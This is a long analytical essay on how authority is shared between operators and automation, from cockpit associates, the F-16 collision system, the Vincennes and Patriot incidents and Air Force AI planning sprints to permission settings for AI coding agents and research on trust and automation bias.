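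*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) examines military helicopters whose commander also directs several reconnaissance drones. The drones fly themselves and accept orders such as scouting a route, but directing them turns the commander into a mission manager who must keep track of events in several places at once. That leaves the commander less attention for the helicopter, so more of the work of running it falls to the other pilot.

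Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended their approach in 2008 by citing the many experiments behind the concepts it uses, such as workload and situation awareness. Cummings defends the levels more modestly. She writes that they gave engineers with no training in human factors a way to think about the options and a language for discussing them, and that nobody meant them as rigid design rules.

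Airlines' experience suggests that levels of automation describe a whole aircraft badly, though a level can describe who makes a single decision, such as when to release decoys. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had begun with policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, then dropped the ranking after trying it in service. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in combinations that have no natural order from less to more automation, so the revised policies let them choose whichever combination suited the situation.

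### Agreements made before takeoff

The designers of Britain's Cognitive Cockpit set authority separately for each task. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe the arrangement as a set of contracts between the pilot and the computer. It had six levels. At the lowest, the pilot did everything. The next four borrowed the army's terms for how one unit supports another:

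- "At call": the computer gave advice if the pilot asked for it.
- "Advisory": it gave advice unasked.
- "In support": it gave advice and acted on it if the pilot authorized the action.
- "Direct support": it acted unless the pilot revoked the action.

At the top level the computer acted alone, although the pilot could still interrupt.

This was a more elaborate form of the pre-authorization DARPA had sketched in 1983. While planning the mission, the pilot chose a default level for each task and the other levels the task could move to. In flight, the pilot could change a level by voice, by touch screen or with switches on the throttle and stick. The computer could also change levels, but only under rules the pilot had already accepted.

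Taylor and colleagues give the example of chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses enemy radar. In their demonstration, the computer released chaff automatically by default. Once less than 30 percent of the supply remained, the contract allowed three lower levels of automation, in which the computer could act unless the pilot revoked the action, only give advice, or leave the job to the pilot. The contract ruled out the two remaining levels. The pilot had therefore settled in advance what the computer could do and when it would lose some of that freedom.

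Contracts are simplest with one pilot. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate served a crew of two, so helping one pilot might mean giving instructions to the other. In a paper in Wright Laboratory's proceedings of the 1994 workshop, Miller and Riley proposed that the associate should serve each pilot within that pilot's area of authority and follow the chain of command when their plans conflicted. It would also have to show whether it was relaying an order from the senior pilot or making a suggestion. The two can look identical on a screen, and the copilot needs to know whether an instruction is open to argument.

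The Cognitive Cockpit demonstration showed that software could run such contracts. It did not compare pilots with and without them, so it is weak evidence that the contracts improve flying.

### From "never" to a rule

When asked what an associate should be allowed to do, pilots tended to answer with principles: it should follow the pilot's lead, the pilot should be able to turn off any part of it, and it must never seize control. John Zenyuh and three colleagues at the firm Search Technology had collected these principles while working on the Pilot's Associate, and they discussed them at the same 1994 workshop. Everyone accepted such principles, but they were too abstract to program.

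Zenyuh's team took the last principle and refined it in steps:

1. The system must never seize control from the pilot.
2. It must never seize control of the flight, except to save the pilot's life.
3. It must never take over thrust or flight management unless the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot is incapable of recovering.
4. If the aircraft's current path and configuration mean that it is about to hit the ground, and recovery would take control inputs beyond the pilot's physical and mental abilities, the automation may recover the aircraft and then hold it straight and level.

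By the fourth step, a ban has become permission for one maneuver in one situation. The exception in the second step is so broad that it could let a machine intervene in almost any dangerous moment of a combat mission. The later steps narrow it by specifying the danger, which controls the machine may take, and what it may do with them.

The team wanted such rules to depend on conditions that instruments could measure. An alternative was to give the software a psychological model of the pilot to calculate the pilot's workload, intentions and focus of attention. From their experience on the Pilot's Associate, Zenyuh and his colleagues concluded that such models did not work well for this purpose, because they needed information about mental states that the machine couldn't get and a kind of judgment it lacked. Pilots also said they would accept help more readily if it depended on things they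 could see for themselves.

So the team preferred rules such as "on final approach, the landing gear should be down" to rules such as "reduce workload". If the gear is still up, the software can warn the pilot without knowing whether the cause is overload, distraction or a decision to go around. The team built a prototype called the Hazard Monitor on this principle. Pilots have to change their altimeter setting when they climb or descend through a certain altitude (18,000 feet in the United States). The monitor was active from liftoff to touchdown, and it could respond at fixed points 500 feet above and below that altitude if the crew had not made the change.

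The fourth step still fails the test Zenyuh and his colleagues set, because no instrument measures a pilot's mental abilities. They acknowledged that they would need more rounds to define both the pilot's capability and an imminent impact.

The Cognitive Cockpit's designers tried to measure the pilot directly, with sensors for brain activity, heart rate and gaze. But by their own analysis, outside conditions are a better guide in the most dangerous case, when the pilot is disoriented and doesn't notice. Taylor and colleagues expected such a pilot's body to give normal, relaxed readings, while the aircraft's drift toward the ground would give a strong warning. Disorientation contributed to about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000, and to 60 deaths.

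### The F-16's last-second rule

Taylor and colleagues reported that the idea of overriding a pilot had "proved hard to sell". The US Air Force later fielded a system that does this, automatic ground collision avoidance, which its F-16s began to carry in 2014. The software repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it started to recover at that moment, and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system, which the pilot can override, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and gives control back.

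This trigger solves the problem that Zenyuh's team left open. The system waits until a pilot who had noticed the ground would normally have pulled up already, so it needs no estimate of what the pilot can do.

Waiting also reduces false alarms. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that took the controls in the middle of an attack run. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. With this ranking, some crashes will happen that the system could have prevented by acting sooner.

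By the early 2020s the system had saved more than ten pilots. One was a student who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The system pulled the jet out of its dive toward the ground.

Few divisions of work between pilot and machine have such clear evidence behind them, partly because of the task. No mission calls for flying into the ground, so the system never has to work out whether the pilot means to do it. It also requires no action from the pilot in the seconds when they are least able to respond. Most of the jobs that an associate was supposed to share are much less clear-cut.

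### An associate that waits

Brand and Schulte built an associate for those less tidy jobs and tested it with military helicopter pilots in a simulator in Germany. Like the Cognitive Cockpit, it estimates how busy the crew is, but mostly from what they are doing. It tracks their gaze, speech and use of the controls, and matches these to a model of the mission's tasks. Each task has a score for its demand on eight kinds of mental resource, such as spatial vision or spoken response. The associate can predict when the crew will have too much to do by adding up the scores for the tasks ahead.

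The assistant's basic rule is to leave the crew alone for as long as possible. When it detects a neglected task, a coming peak in workload or a sudden danger, it checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. If they aren't but could handle it on top of their other work, the assistant alerts them. If the extra task would overload them, it simplifies the task, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button. It takes over a task only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high.

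In one mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached the landing zone. The pilot was handling a difficult takeoff while checking the helicopter's position on the map, and had not run the checklist that also switches on the electronic warfare system, so the associate ran it automatically. In another mission, the commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next stretch of the route. The associate had the planning software propose the missing task, then itself accepted the proposal because time was short. The pilots approved of both interventions.

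The pilots rated 45 interventions in detail. They found 87 percent useful and judged the type of help appropriate in 93 percent, but they clearly understood which type they were getting in only 78 percent. In 11 percent the associate took away too much work, and in 14 percent it did too little. Brand and Schulte report that the associate prevented the loss of the simulated helicopter several times, at least once by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown.

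Those rescues are more convincing than the ratings, because landing a helicopter with its wheels up is dangerous regardless of the pilot's opinion of the software. But the crews never flew the same missions without the associate. Some might have remembered the landing gear in time without help, or forgotten it because they had come to expect help. The study also had few pilots, as Brand and Schulte acknowledge.

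Other research makes it plausible that automation helps when it adjusts how much it does. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies of such automation from 2000 to 2025, in settings relevant to industry, and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

### Permission modes for AI agents

Coding agents divide authority more crudely than most of these systems. The harness around the model typically offers a few settings, which users often combine. One is sandboxing, which runs the agent's commands in an environment that limits which files and network connections they can reach.

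| Setting | How it works | Closest older arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The agent waits for the user to approve an action | Level 5 of the ten levels; "in support" in the Cognitive Cockpit |
| Allow list | Listed kinds of action go ahead and others wait | Pre-authorization for each task |
| Automatic approval | The agent acts without waiting, and the user can interrupt | Level 7; the Cognitive Cockpit's automatic level |
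| Sandboxing | The environment blocks actions outside set limits | Flight controls that refuse maneuvers the aircraft cannot survive |

These settings follow several of the old rules. The user stays formally in charge, can stop the agent and can grant permission in advance. The allow list also meets Zenyuh's demand for observable conditions, because the harness checks the text of a command against a list, which doesn't require inferring anyone's state of mind.

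But the text of a command can be a poor guide to what it does. Many developers let their agent run tests without asking, even though a test is a program that the agent may have just written. Permission to run tests can therefore amount to permission to run almost anything, unless a sandbox limits the damage. The F-16's trigger avoids this weakness because it measures the danger directly, using the distance between the aircraft's path and the ground.

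Approval prompts also come late in the task, usually after the agent has gathered the information, analyzed it and chosen what to do, so they cover only the fourth stage. Someone who approves an edit to a test has not weighed that edit against correcting the program. If the lumberjack research is right about the stage at which automation starts to cause problems, an agent that asked for approval of every action would still be automating past that point, however carefully the user answered. Some agents can present a plan before they start, which brings the user in at the third stage. This helps most if the plan names the alternatives, because a user who sees only one option has little to compare it with.

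Agent harnesses mostly lack a feature of the cockpit designs, permission that changes with circumstances. The chaff contract became stricter as the supply ran down, while a typical allow list is fixed. A harness could let an agent delete files only while a recent backup exists, or go back to asking the user for approval once the agent has spent a certain amount of money. Both conditions are easy for a program to check.

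The second is a way of matching the interruption to the need. The German associate first worked out whether the crew needed help, then chose the mildest kind that would be enough. An agent's harness often shows much the same dialog box for renaming a file as for publishing software to thousands of customers, and it can't tell whether the user is reading closely or in a meeting. Even without tracking the user's gaze, it could sort requests by how hard each action would be to undo, so that the user could see which ones deserve attention.

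Of the four settings, sandboxing is most like the F-16's system, because it works whether or not anyone is watching. It is harder to set well, because an F-16 pilot never wants to hit the ground, whereas a developer sometimes wants to delete a database or send data to another company's server. A sandbox that blocks all such actions will get in the way of real work, and users will be tempted to switch it off, as pilots would have done with a collision system that intervened too early. A looser sandbox will let some harmful actions through, and the user will have to rely on approval to stop those.

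## Did command assistants improve decisions under pressure?

A command assistant helps someone choose a plan for a fleet, a ship's defense or an airstrike. Like an AI agent that asks its user to accept a proposed plan, it does most of its work before the person decides. Such software has saved staffs a lot of time since the 1980s. The evidence that it improves their decisions is more mixed, and the effect depends largely on what the software shows people and when.

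### Fifteen hours of planning in ninety minutes

The battle management system in DARPA's 1983 plan soon became three programs. Two were for the Navy, one at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and one aboard ships. The third, AirLand Battle Management, was meant to help Army corps staffs plan ground operations. The Navy's programs produced clearer results than the Army's.

In 1985, the developers installed their computers in a room near the operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The room received the same live data as the headquarters, but the developers isolated the room so the software could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software under working conditions, and the developers used their comments to improve its rules and screens. The first of five expert systems arrived in June 1986. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987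 the system could do planning work in as little as 90 minutes that used to take fifteen hours. The first expert system went into regular use, helping to monitor ships across the Pacific.

Slow computing was less of a problem here than it was for the Pilot's Associate, because a fleet staff, unlike a fighter pilot, can wait an hour and a half for an answer. The live data also helped, because the officers could see at once how the software handled real reports. By contrast, many of the shipboard program's developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data, gave the Navy a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it had done. That system still could not run in real time when it left on a six-month deployment in 1986.

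The drop in planning time from fifteen hours to 90 minutes measures only speed. The Good Science Project doesn't compare the plans themselves, such as by reporting how often officers rejected the software's plans or whether ships ended up in better places. The Navy's decision to use the system is some evidence of quality, since officers who had tested it on their own data would probably have noticed if its plans were bad. But a staff that spends fifteen hours on a plan may find problems that nobody finds in 90 minutes.

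### What the crew of the Vincennes reported

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers tracked many aircraft at once and displayed them to the crew.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Yet the crew had told their captain, Will Rogers, that the climbing Airbus was a descending F-14 fighter.

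The wrong identification began with a transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Soon after the airliner took off, a crewman queried it and received a military code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code, and the reply may have come from another aircraft. The crewman had set the query to cover the area around the airport, which Iran's air force also used, and the query area did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the contact could be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label. Aegis could not have determined whether the contact was an F-14, because the Navy had not designed it to identify aircraft types.

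The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the crewman responsible for tactical information began reporting that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The airliner was above 13,000 feet at the time. Three other crew members also believed it was descending, although Crowe noted that they may have got the idea from one another. The inquiry never reconciled their belief with the recorded data.

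*The Fog of War*, a later history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, offers an explanation for at least one of the reports. Aegis gave each contact a track number. *Vincennes* had been following the airliner as 4474, but the system matched it with a track from another ship, the frigate *Sides*, and used that ship's number, 4131. The computer then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was correctly told that it was descending, but the number now referred to the jet.

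Fogarty suspected that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data had played a major part. This is compatible with the track number explanation, because reassigning the number produced a false reading that a crew already expecting an attack had little reason to question.

Crowe doubted that the altitude report decided the outcome. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than five minutes to act. The aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was flying straight at him and ignored his warnings. Crowe has a point, but he was reviewing the conduct of his own forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had also at first incorrectly told the public that the aircraft was diving.

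The captain of the *Sides* had correctly judged that the contact was an airliner. His radar showed a gradual climb, and he had detected none of the electronic signals an F-14 would give off. But he assumed that the Aegis ship's crew had better information than he did, so he did not pass on his assessment.

### The Navy redesigns the display

Crowe recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room and thought a commander needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy also started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the program produced.

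The researchers first studied how commanding officers and their tactical action officers made decisions. The officers seldom compared options. In 87 percent of the exchanges about what was going on, they matched events to patterns they had seen before, and in 12 percent they built a story to explain something new. When they chose a response, they nearly always recognized one that the rules of engagement provided.

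In tests that simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, experienced officers using existing equipment made errors much like those on the *Vincennes*. They confused track numbers, remembering 7003 as 7033, and recalled a descending aircraft as an ascending one. They also held on to their first view of a contact after the evidence had changed. Similar mistakes by other experienced crews suggest that the equipment was part of the problem in 1988.

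The team decided not to automate the decision. The display would leave as much of the choice as possible to the officers and would present data the ship already had in a more useful form. Its main parts each addressed a particular difficulty:

- A side view plotted the contact's altitude and distance over time, together with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own. An arrow showed whether it was climbing or descending.
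- A timeline listed the actions that the battle orders called for, when to take each one, and which ones the crew had already taken.
- A panel called "basis for assessment" set out the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat, along with the assumptions that each view required.

The third panel is unusual because it lists facts that don't fit the conclusion, while most assistants of the period gave only a conclusion and the reasons for it. With this panel, an officer on the *Vincennes* might have seen "F-14" beside a list of facts that didn't fit that identification.

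Eight expert Navy teams tried an earlier version of the display in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two with only their usual equipment, in varying order. With the display, the teams communicated significantly less to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the display 66 percent of the time.

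This is better evidence than the time saving at Pearl Harbor because it concerns what the officers noticed and did. It is less clear whether the display would help prevent accidents like the one that prompted the research. Quicker defensive action helps against a real attack, but the *Vincennes* had fired on an airliner, and the three main results do not include how often teams wrongly engaged neutral aircraft. The researchers also lacked the resources to test the parts of the display separately, so the improvement could have come from the simple arrow or the panel of contrary evidence. They dropped one part that officers disliked, which used colored squares to show how closely a contact matched known threats.

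### A poor suggestion shown early

The TADMUS team left the choice to the officers. Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy tested what happens when a computer proposes an answer first. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), they asked 30 airline pilots to plan a new route for an aircraft in flight after the weather ahead had changed.

Each pilot used one of three versions of the same software. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits, such as the most turbulence they would accept, and ask the computer for a route that met them. The third version proposed a route by itself as soon as a problem appeared, although pilots could still sketch alternatives or change the limits. All the pilots could examine the weather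 and try their own routes, so the versions differed mainly in how much of the search the computer did and whether it proposed a route before the pilot had begun to think about the problem.

The computer often proposed good routes, and it could search many more than a pilot could sketch. But it handled uncertainty poorly. A forecast storm can easily grow or drift, and an experienced pilot leaves room for that. The software did not, so it sometimes recommended a route that was efficient if the forecast held but unwise to fly.

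*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) added a study of airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. In a scenario where the computer's recommendation was poor, showing it early led to a 30 percent increase in people choosing an inappropriate plan, compared with those who received no recommendation.

Many of these people did look at the situation before agreeing, which makes the result more troubling than laziness would be. The recommendation affected how they judged the weather as well as which route they picked. Someone who starts with a route between two storms tends to ask the narrower question of whether the gap is wide enough, while someone who starts with a blank map may never consider flying between them.

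### Showing limits in place of a route

A more recent experiment separated two kinds of help that the flight-planning software had combined. Friesen, Borst and colleagues tested eight helicopter pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology (*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, 2022). The pilots had to fly past areas of bad weather to a series of targets without running out of fuel.

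Of the three map displays, the plain one showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The second added a suggested route, the shortest safe path with no more than one turn. The third showed limits instead of a route, and the pilot chose the turning point. It shaded every point where the pilot could safely make a single turn, and drew ellipses around the direct path to show how much distance each turning point would add.

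On each course, the researchers included one situation that the software could not handle. Sometimes the best route ran through a gap between two storms and needed two turns, which the software never considered. Other times a new storm appeared on the map, but the software left it out of its calculations. The numbers below show how many pilots out of eight chose the best route.

| Display | Gap between storms | New storm | Total out of 16 |
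|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Suggested route | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Limits shown | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Every pilot found the gap with the plain map, but six of the eight missed it with the suggested route, even though the map showed the same storms. This difference was statistically significant. The difference for the new storm was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

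For the new storm, the suggested line was visibly wrong because it ran straight through bad weather. The pilots knew this, but half of them still went around the storm on the side the line had pointed to, which was the longer way. Three of the seven pilots whose fuel estimates the researchers counted also overestimated how far they could get in this situation, while none did so with the plain map.

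The pilots liked the suggested route best, and their preference was clearest when the new storm appeared. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have valued convenience over the result, or may not have known that their choices were worse. Either way, the finding weakens the evidence from the Army's helicopter associate and Germany's CAMA, because that evidence rests heavily on pilots' approval.

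The suggested route worked well when the software's assumptions held. On the course without a new storm, pilots using it never overestimated their ability to finish, while pilots with the other two displays overestimated it several times. Some pilots found the display of limits hard to learn and a lot of work, and it led to no better choices than the plain map. Eight pilots, five of them with only private licenses, are too few to establish how large these effects are. But the result is consistent with Layton's experiments nearly thirty years earlier, which used different software and a different kind of aircraft.

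### Letting the person plan first

If an early suggestion narrows people's thinking, one remedy is critiquing, in which a person makes a plan first and the machine then comments on it. For example, a doctor might choose a drug and a dose, and the program would flag the dose only if it was too high for a patient with weak kidneys.

Some of the first programs designed to critique a user's plan were medical. Perry Miller built ATTENDING at Yale in the early 1980s to comment on an anesthetist's plan for a patient and discuss the risks of the alternatives. At Stanford, doctors using ONCOCIN, a cancer treatment program, complained about having to override its recommendations when they disagreed over details. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted it so that the doctor could enter a plan first and the program would explain any important differences from its own.

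Smith later tested the idea with Stephanie Guerlain and others in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Hospital laboratory staff had to work out which antibodies were present in a patient's blood, a task with many steps in which a mistake can be dangerous. For one group, the program pointed out steps that looked mistaken or incomplete as they marked their conclusions on the screen. This group made far fewer errors than staff who used the same screens without the criticism. They also did better on a case that exceeded the program's knowledge, although some still got it wrong.

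That last result contrasts with the flight-planning experiments. Both programs worked from incomplete information. In the route planner, this led people toward a bad plan, but the blood-typing critic still helped people who had already done their own analysis. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, since identifying antibodies follows a fairly standard procedure, unlike routing around storms.

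Critiquing saves little time, because the person does the whole job before the machine contributes. The machine can also comment only on a plan the person was able to make. A system that flags every small difference soon becomes a nuisance, just as the ONCOCIN doctors had found overriding the system a nuisance. Critiquing is therefore a poor fit for a missile crew with a minute to act, the setting in which the most serious failures of a command assistant occurred.

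### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defense system that can identify a target, recommend an attack and, in its automatic mode, launch missiles without a further order. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. The system was in automatic mode, so an order to make the launchers ready was enough to start the attack.

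The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, to study what had gone wrong. By his count, US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that war, nine against real missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. A crew that trusted the system completely would therefore have been right most of the time.

Hawley attributed the losses to how the Army trained and staffed its crews as well as to the software's misclassifications, a serious problem that earlier tests had revealed. He set out his analysis most fully in *Patriot Wars* (2017), for the Center for a New American Security. Patriot's designers had automated much of the work and left the crew to supervise, but the Army had not worked out what effective supervision required. It treated automation as a reason to train people less. Crews practiced set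 drills, in which the right response was to follow the system's recommendation quickly, and had little preparation for an ambiguous track or a faulty classification. Personnel rules also reassigned soldiers before they had gained much experience.

Command culture made this worse. Hawley described an emphasis on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. An operator who wanted to hold fire for another twenty seconds would have had to go against both what the screen showed and the unit's habits.

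His remedy was to train fewer, better crews to a higher standard than the old manual systems had required, because a supervisor has to understand both air defense and the ways the machine can fail. This is a good argument, but it comes from a study of accidents, not an experiment, so it can't establish how better-trained crews would have performed in March 2003. The British inquiry into the Tornado also found causes that extra training could have only partly made up for, including a failure in the aircraft's identification equipment and the battery's poor links to the wider air picture.

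The *Vincennes* crew misreported accurate sensor data, while Patriot crews accepted the system's incorrect classification. In both cases, people had the formal right to decide but very little time to use it, and nothing on the screen strongly supported the alternative.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in experiments in Las Vegas, most of them called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, mostly from private companies, spend about two weeks building the tools alongside officers who manage air battles. The tools match weapons to targets or draw up "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans.

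| Experiment | Speed | Quality of plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Officially on par with people |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Up to 90 percent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97 percent workable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure given |
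| DASH, July 2026 | No figure given | No figure given |

The first row comes from the defense news site Breaking Defense. Accounts of the second experiment differ. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude told reporters some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without considering the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were flawed about as often, and the next experiment suggests that they may have been.

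In DASH 3, in September 2025, the best tool beat people by a wide margin on speed and quality combined. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under stress with an hour to solve them. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it beforehand so its software could read it. The comparison was also between the best of several tools and the typical human result. A crew working on familiar problems with its own equipment would surely have done better than 48 percent.

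Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and real wars also present tired people with unfamiliar problems. A sensible commander in that hour would have wanted the machine's plans. The associate programs of the 1980s never came close to a gap that large.

The Air Force has not published how many unworkable plans its officers caught, so the results do not show how well people reviewed the plans. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 per problem. One tool in that experiment had a validity rate of 70 percent. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. At 97 percent, 180 would be faulty, but they would be harder to find. Claude insisted that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

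Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the officers, began as a skeptic but came to trust the tools more because some of the AI's output was "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Building on a draft this way is reasonable, but the Delft pilots did the same with a wrong route, correcting the part that crossed the storm and keeping the rest.

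In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. One recommended options for dealing with a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and the last built a full plan. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the plans also improved in the second week, but by then the software had changed and the officers were more familiar with it.

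Chaining tools makes review harder. If each of three steps were right 97 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 91 percent of the time. An officer who checks only the final plan would also have trouble noticing that the first tool had misjudged the target. The next sprint, in July 2026, turned to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, as Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Such problems are closer to real command, and they make the percentage of "workable" plans less informative.

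### Accepting an agent's plan

An agent that presents its plan before starting work lets the user object to the approach. People in the experiments by Layton's team and at Delft could likewise reject the computer's route, and they had what they needed to find a better one, but many still didn't find one.

The most likely failure with agents is therefore that a user reads the plan, improves it and approves the wrong approach. Suppose a web page loads slowly and an agent proposes storing copies of its results. The user notices that the copies could go out of date and asks the agent to refresh them every minute. The agent agrees, and the user feels the review has worked. Neither has considered that one badly written database query is causing the delay.

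How much this narrowing effect matters depends on how good the agent is compared with the person. In DASH 3, an officer who accepted every plan from the best tool would have had twice as many workable plans as one who relied on plans written by people. The narrowing does little harm to a user who couldn't have written a decent plan, since there was no better idea to lose. It does the most harm when the user has information that the agent lacks, such as a customer's habits or a change due next month. The Delft pilots were in that position when the software ignored a storm they could see.

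Critiquing requires users to write a full plan first, which would give up most of the time agents save. It would be quicker for users to write down a few requirements and a first guess at the cause before seeing the agent's plan. The agent could also offer two plans with different approaches and show the evidence against each, much as the TADMUS panel did for a possible threat. No experiment here has tested these measures with AI agents.

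## When do people rely on automation they ought to doubt?

The Patriot crews of 2003 had a system that was usually right, and their screens gave little sign of when it was wrong. Anyone who oversees a reliable machine faces a similar problem. Checking everything would cancel most of the machine's benefit, so the overseer has to judge when to check.

Human factors researchers distinguish calibrated trust from two errors, complacency and automation bias. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of other available evidence.

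Suppose a program warns the pilot when an engine gets too hot. A pilot with calibrated trust relies on the program in ordinary flight but watches the temperature gauge after a mechanic reports a loose sensor. A complacent pilot stops looking at the gauge because the warning has always come in time. A pilot with automation bias may look at the gauge but dismiss a high reading because no warning has come, or shut down a healthy engine because one has. Looking more often would help the complacent pilot, but the biased pilot already has the evidence and gives it too little weight.

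### How trust grows and how it breaks

In 1987, Bonnie Muir of the University of Toronto published one of the first detailed theories of trust in machines, adapting research on trust between people in close relationships. In her account, a user first trusts a machine because it is predictable, meaning it does the same thing each time. After seeing it cope with harder conditions, the user comes to regard it as dependable. Eventually the user has faith in it, and expects it to cope with situations that are new to them both.

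In an experiment published in 1996, Muir and Neville Moray tested this in a simulated milk-pasteurizing plant and found roughly the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of people's trust early on, and predictability mattered more later. This makes sense for machines, because a new user has no record to go on and has to start from an assumption. People also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components.

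John Lee and Moray studied how people lose trust in automation, using a simulated juice plant in which a pump sometimes failed to follow its settings. In 1992 they reported that trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered only gradually over later trials, even after the pump was working properly again. In a 1994 follow-up, they found that people tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand. A novice may therefore keep using a system they know is poor because they expect to do worse without it.

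Lee and Katrina See reviewed this research in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, and workload, time pressure or a manager's orders can lead people to rely on a system they don't trust or not rely on one they do. People base their trust on what the system has done, how it works and what its designers built it for.

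Lee and See also observed that a user's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for particular tasks. A coding agent may be excellent at writing tests and bad at handling time zones. A user who trusts it moderately on both will check its tests more than necessary and its time zone code too little.

Aircrew can trust an automated system with some tasks and doubt it on others. At the 1994 workshop in Cambridge, whose proceedings Wright Laboratory published, J. Davies described a demonstration of Britain's Mission Management Aid to nine aircrew. They readily accepted that it should manage fuel and time, but nearly all of them resisted giving it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position and for electronic warfare. Two objected that its route planner ignored factors they normally considered, such as the weather. Many also doubted that its sensor data would be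 good enough, which Davies attributed partly to their experience with existing radar warning receivers.

### Pilots who left the automation on

Those nine aircrew gave opinions after a scripted demonstration. Victor Riley of Honeywell studied what people do, in four experiments that he and Christopher Miller summarized at the same workshop. Participants played a simple computer game with two simultaneous tasks, one of which they could hand to an automatic system. Riley varied the reliability of the automation, the workload, the complexity of the task and the consequences of errors. The highest scorer in each condition won a cash prize.

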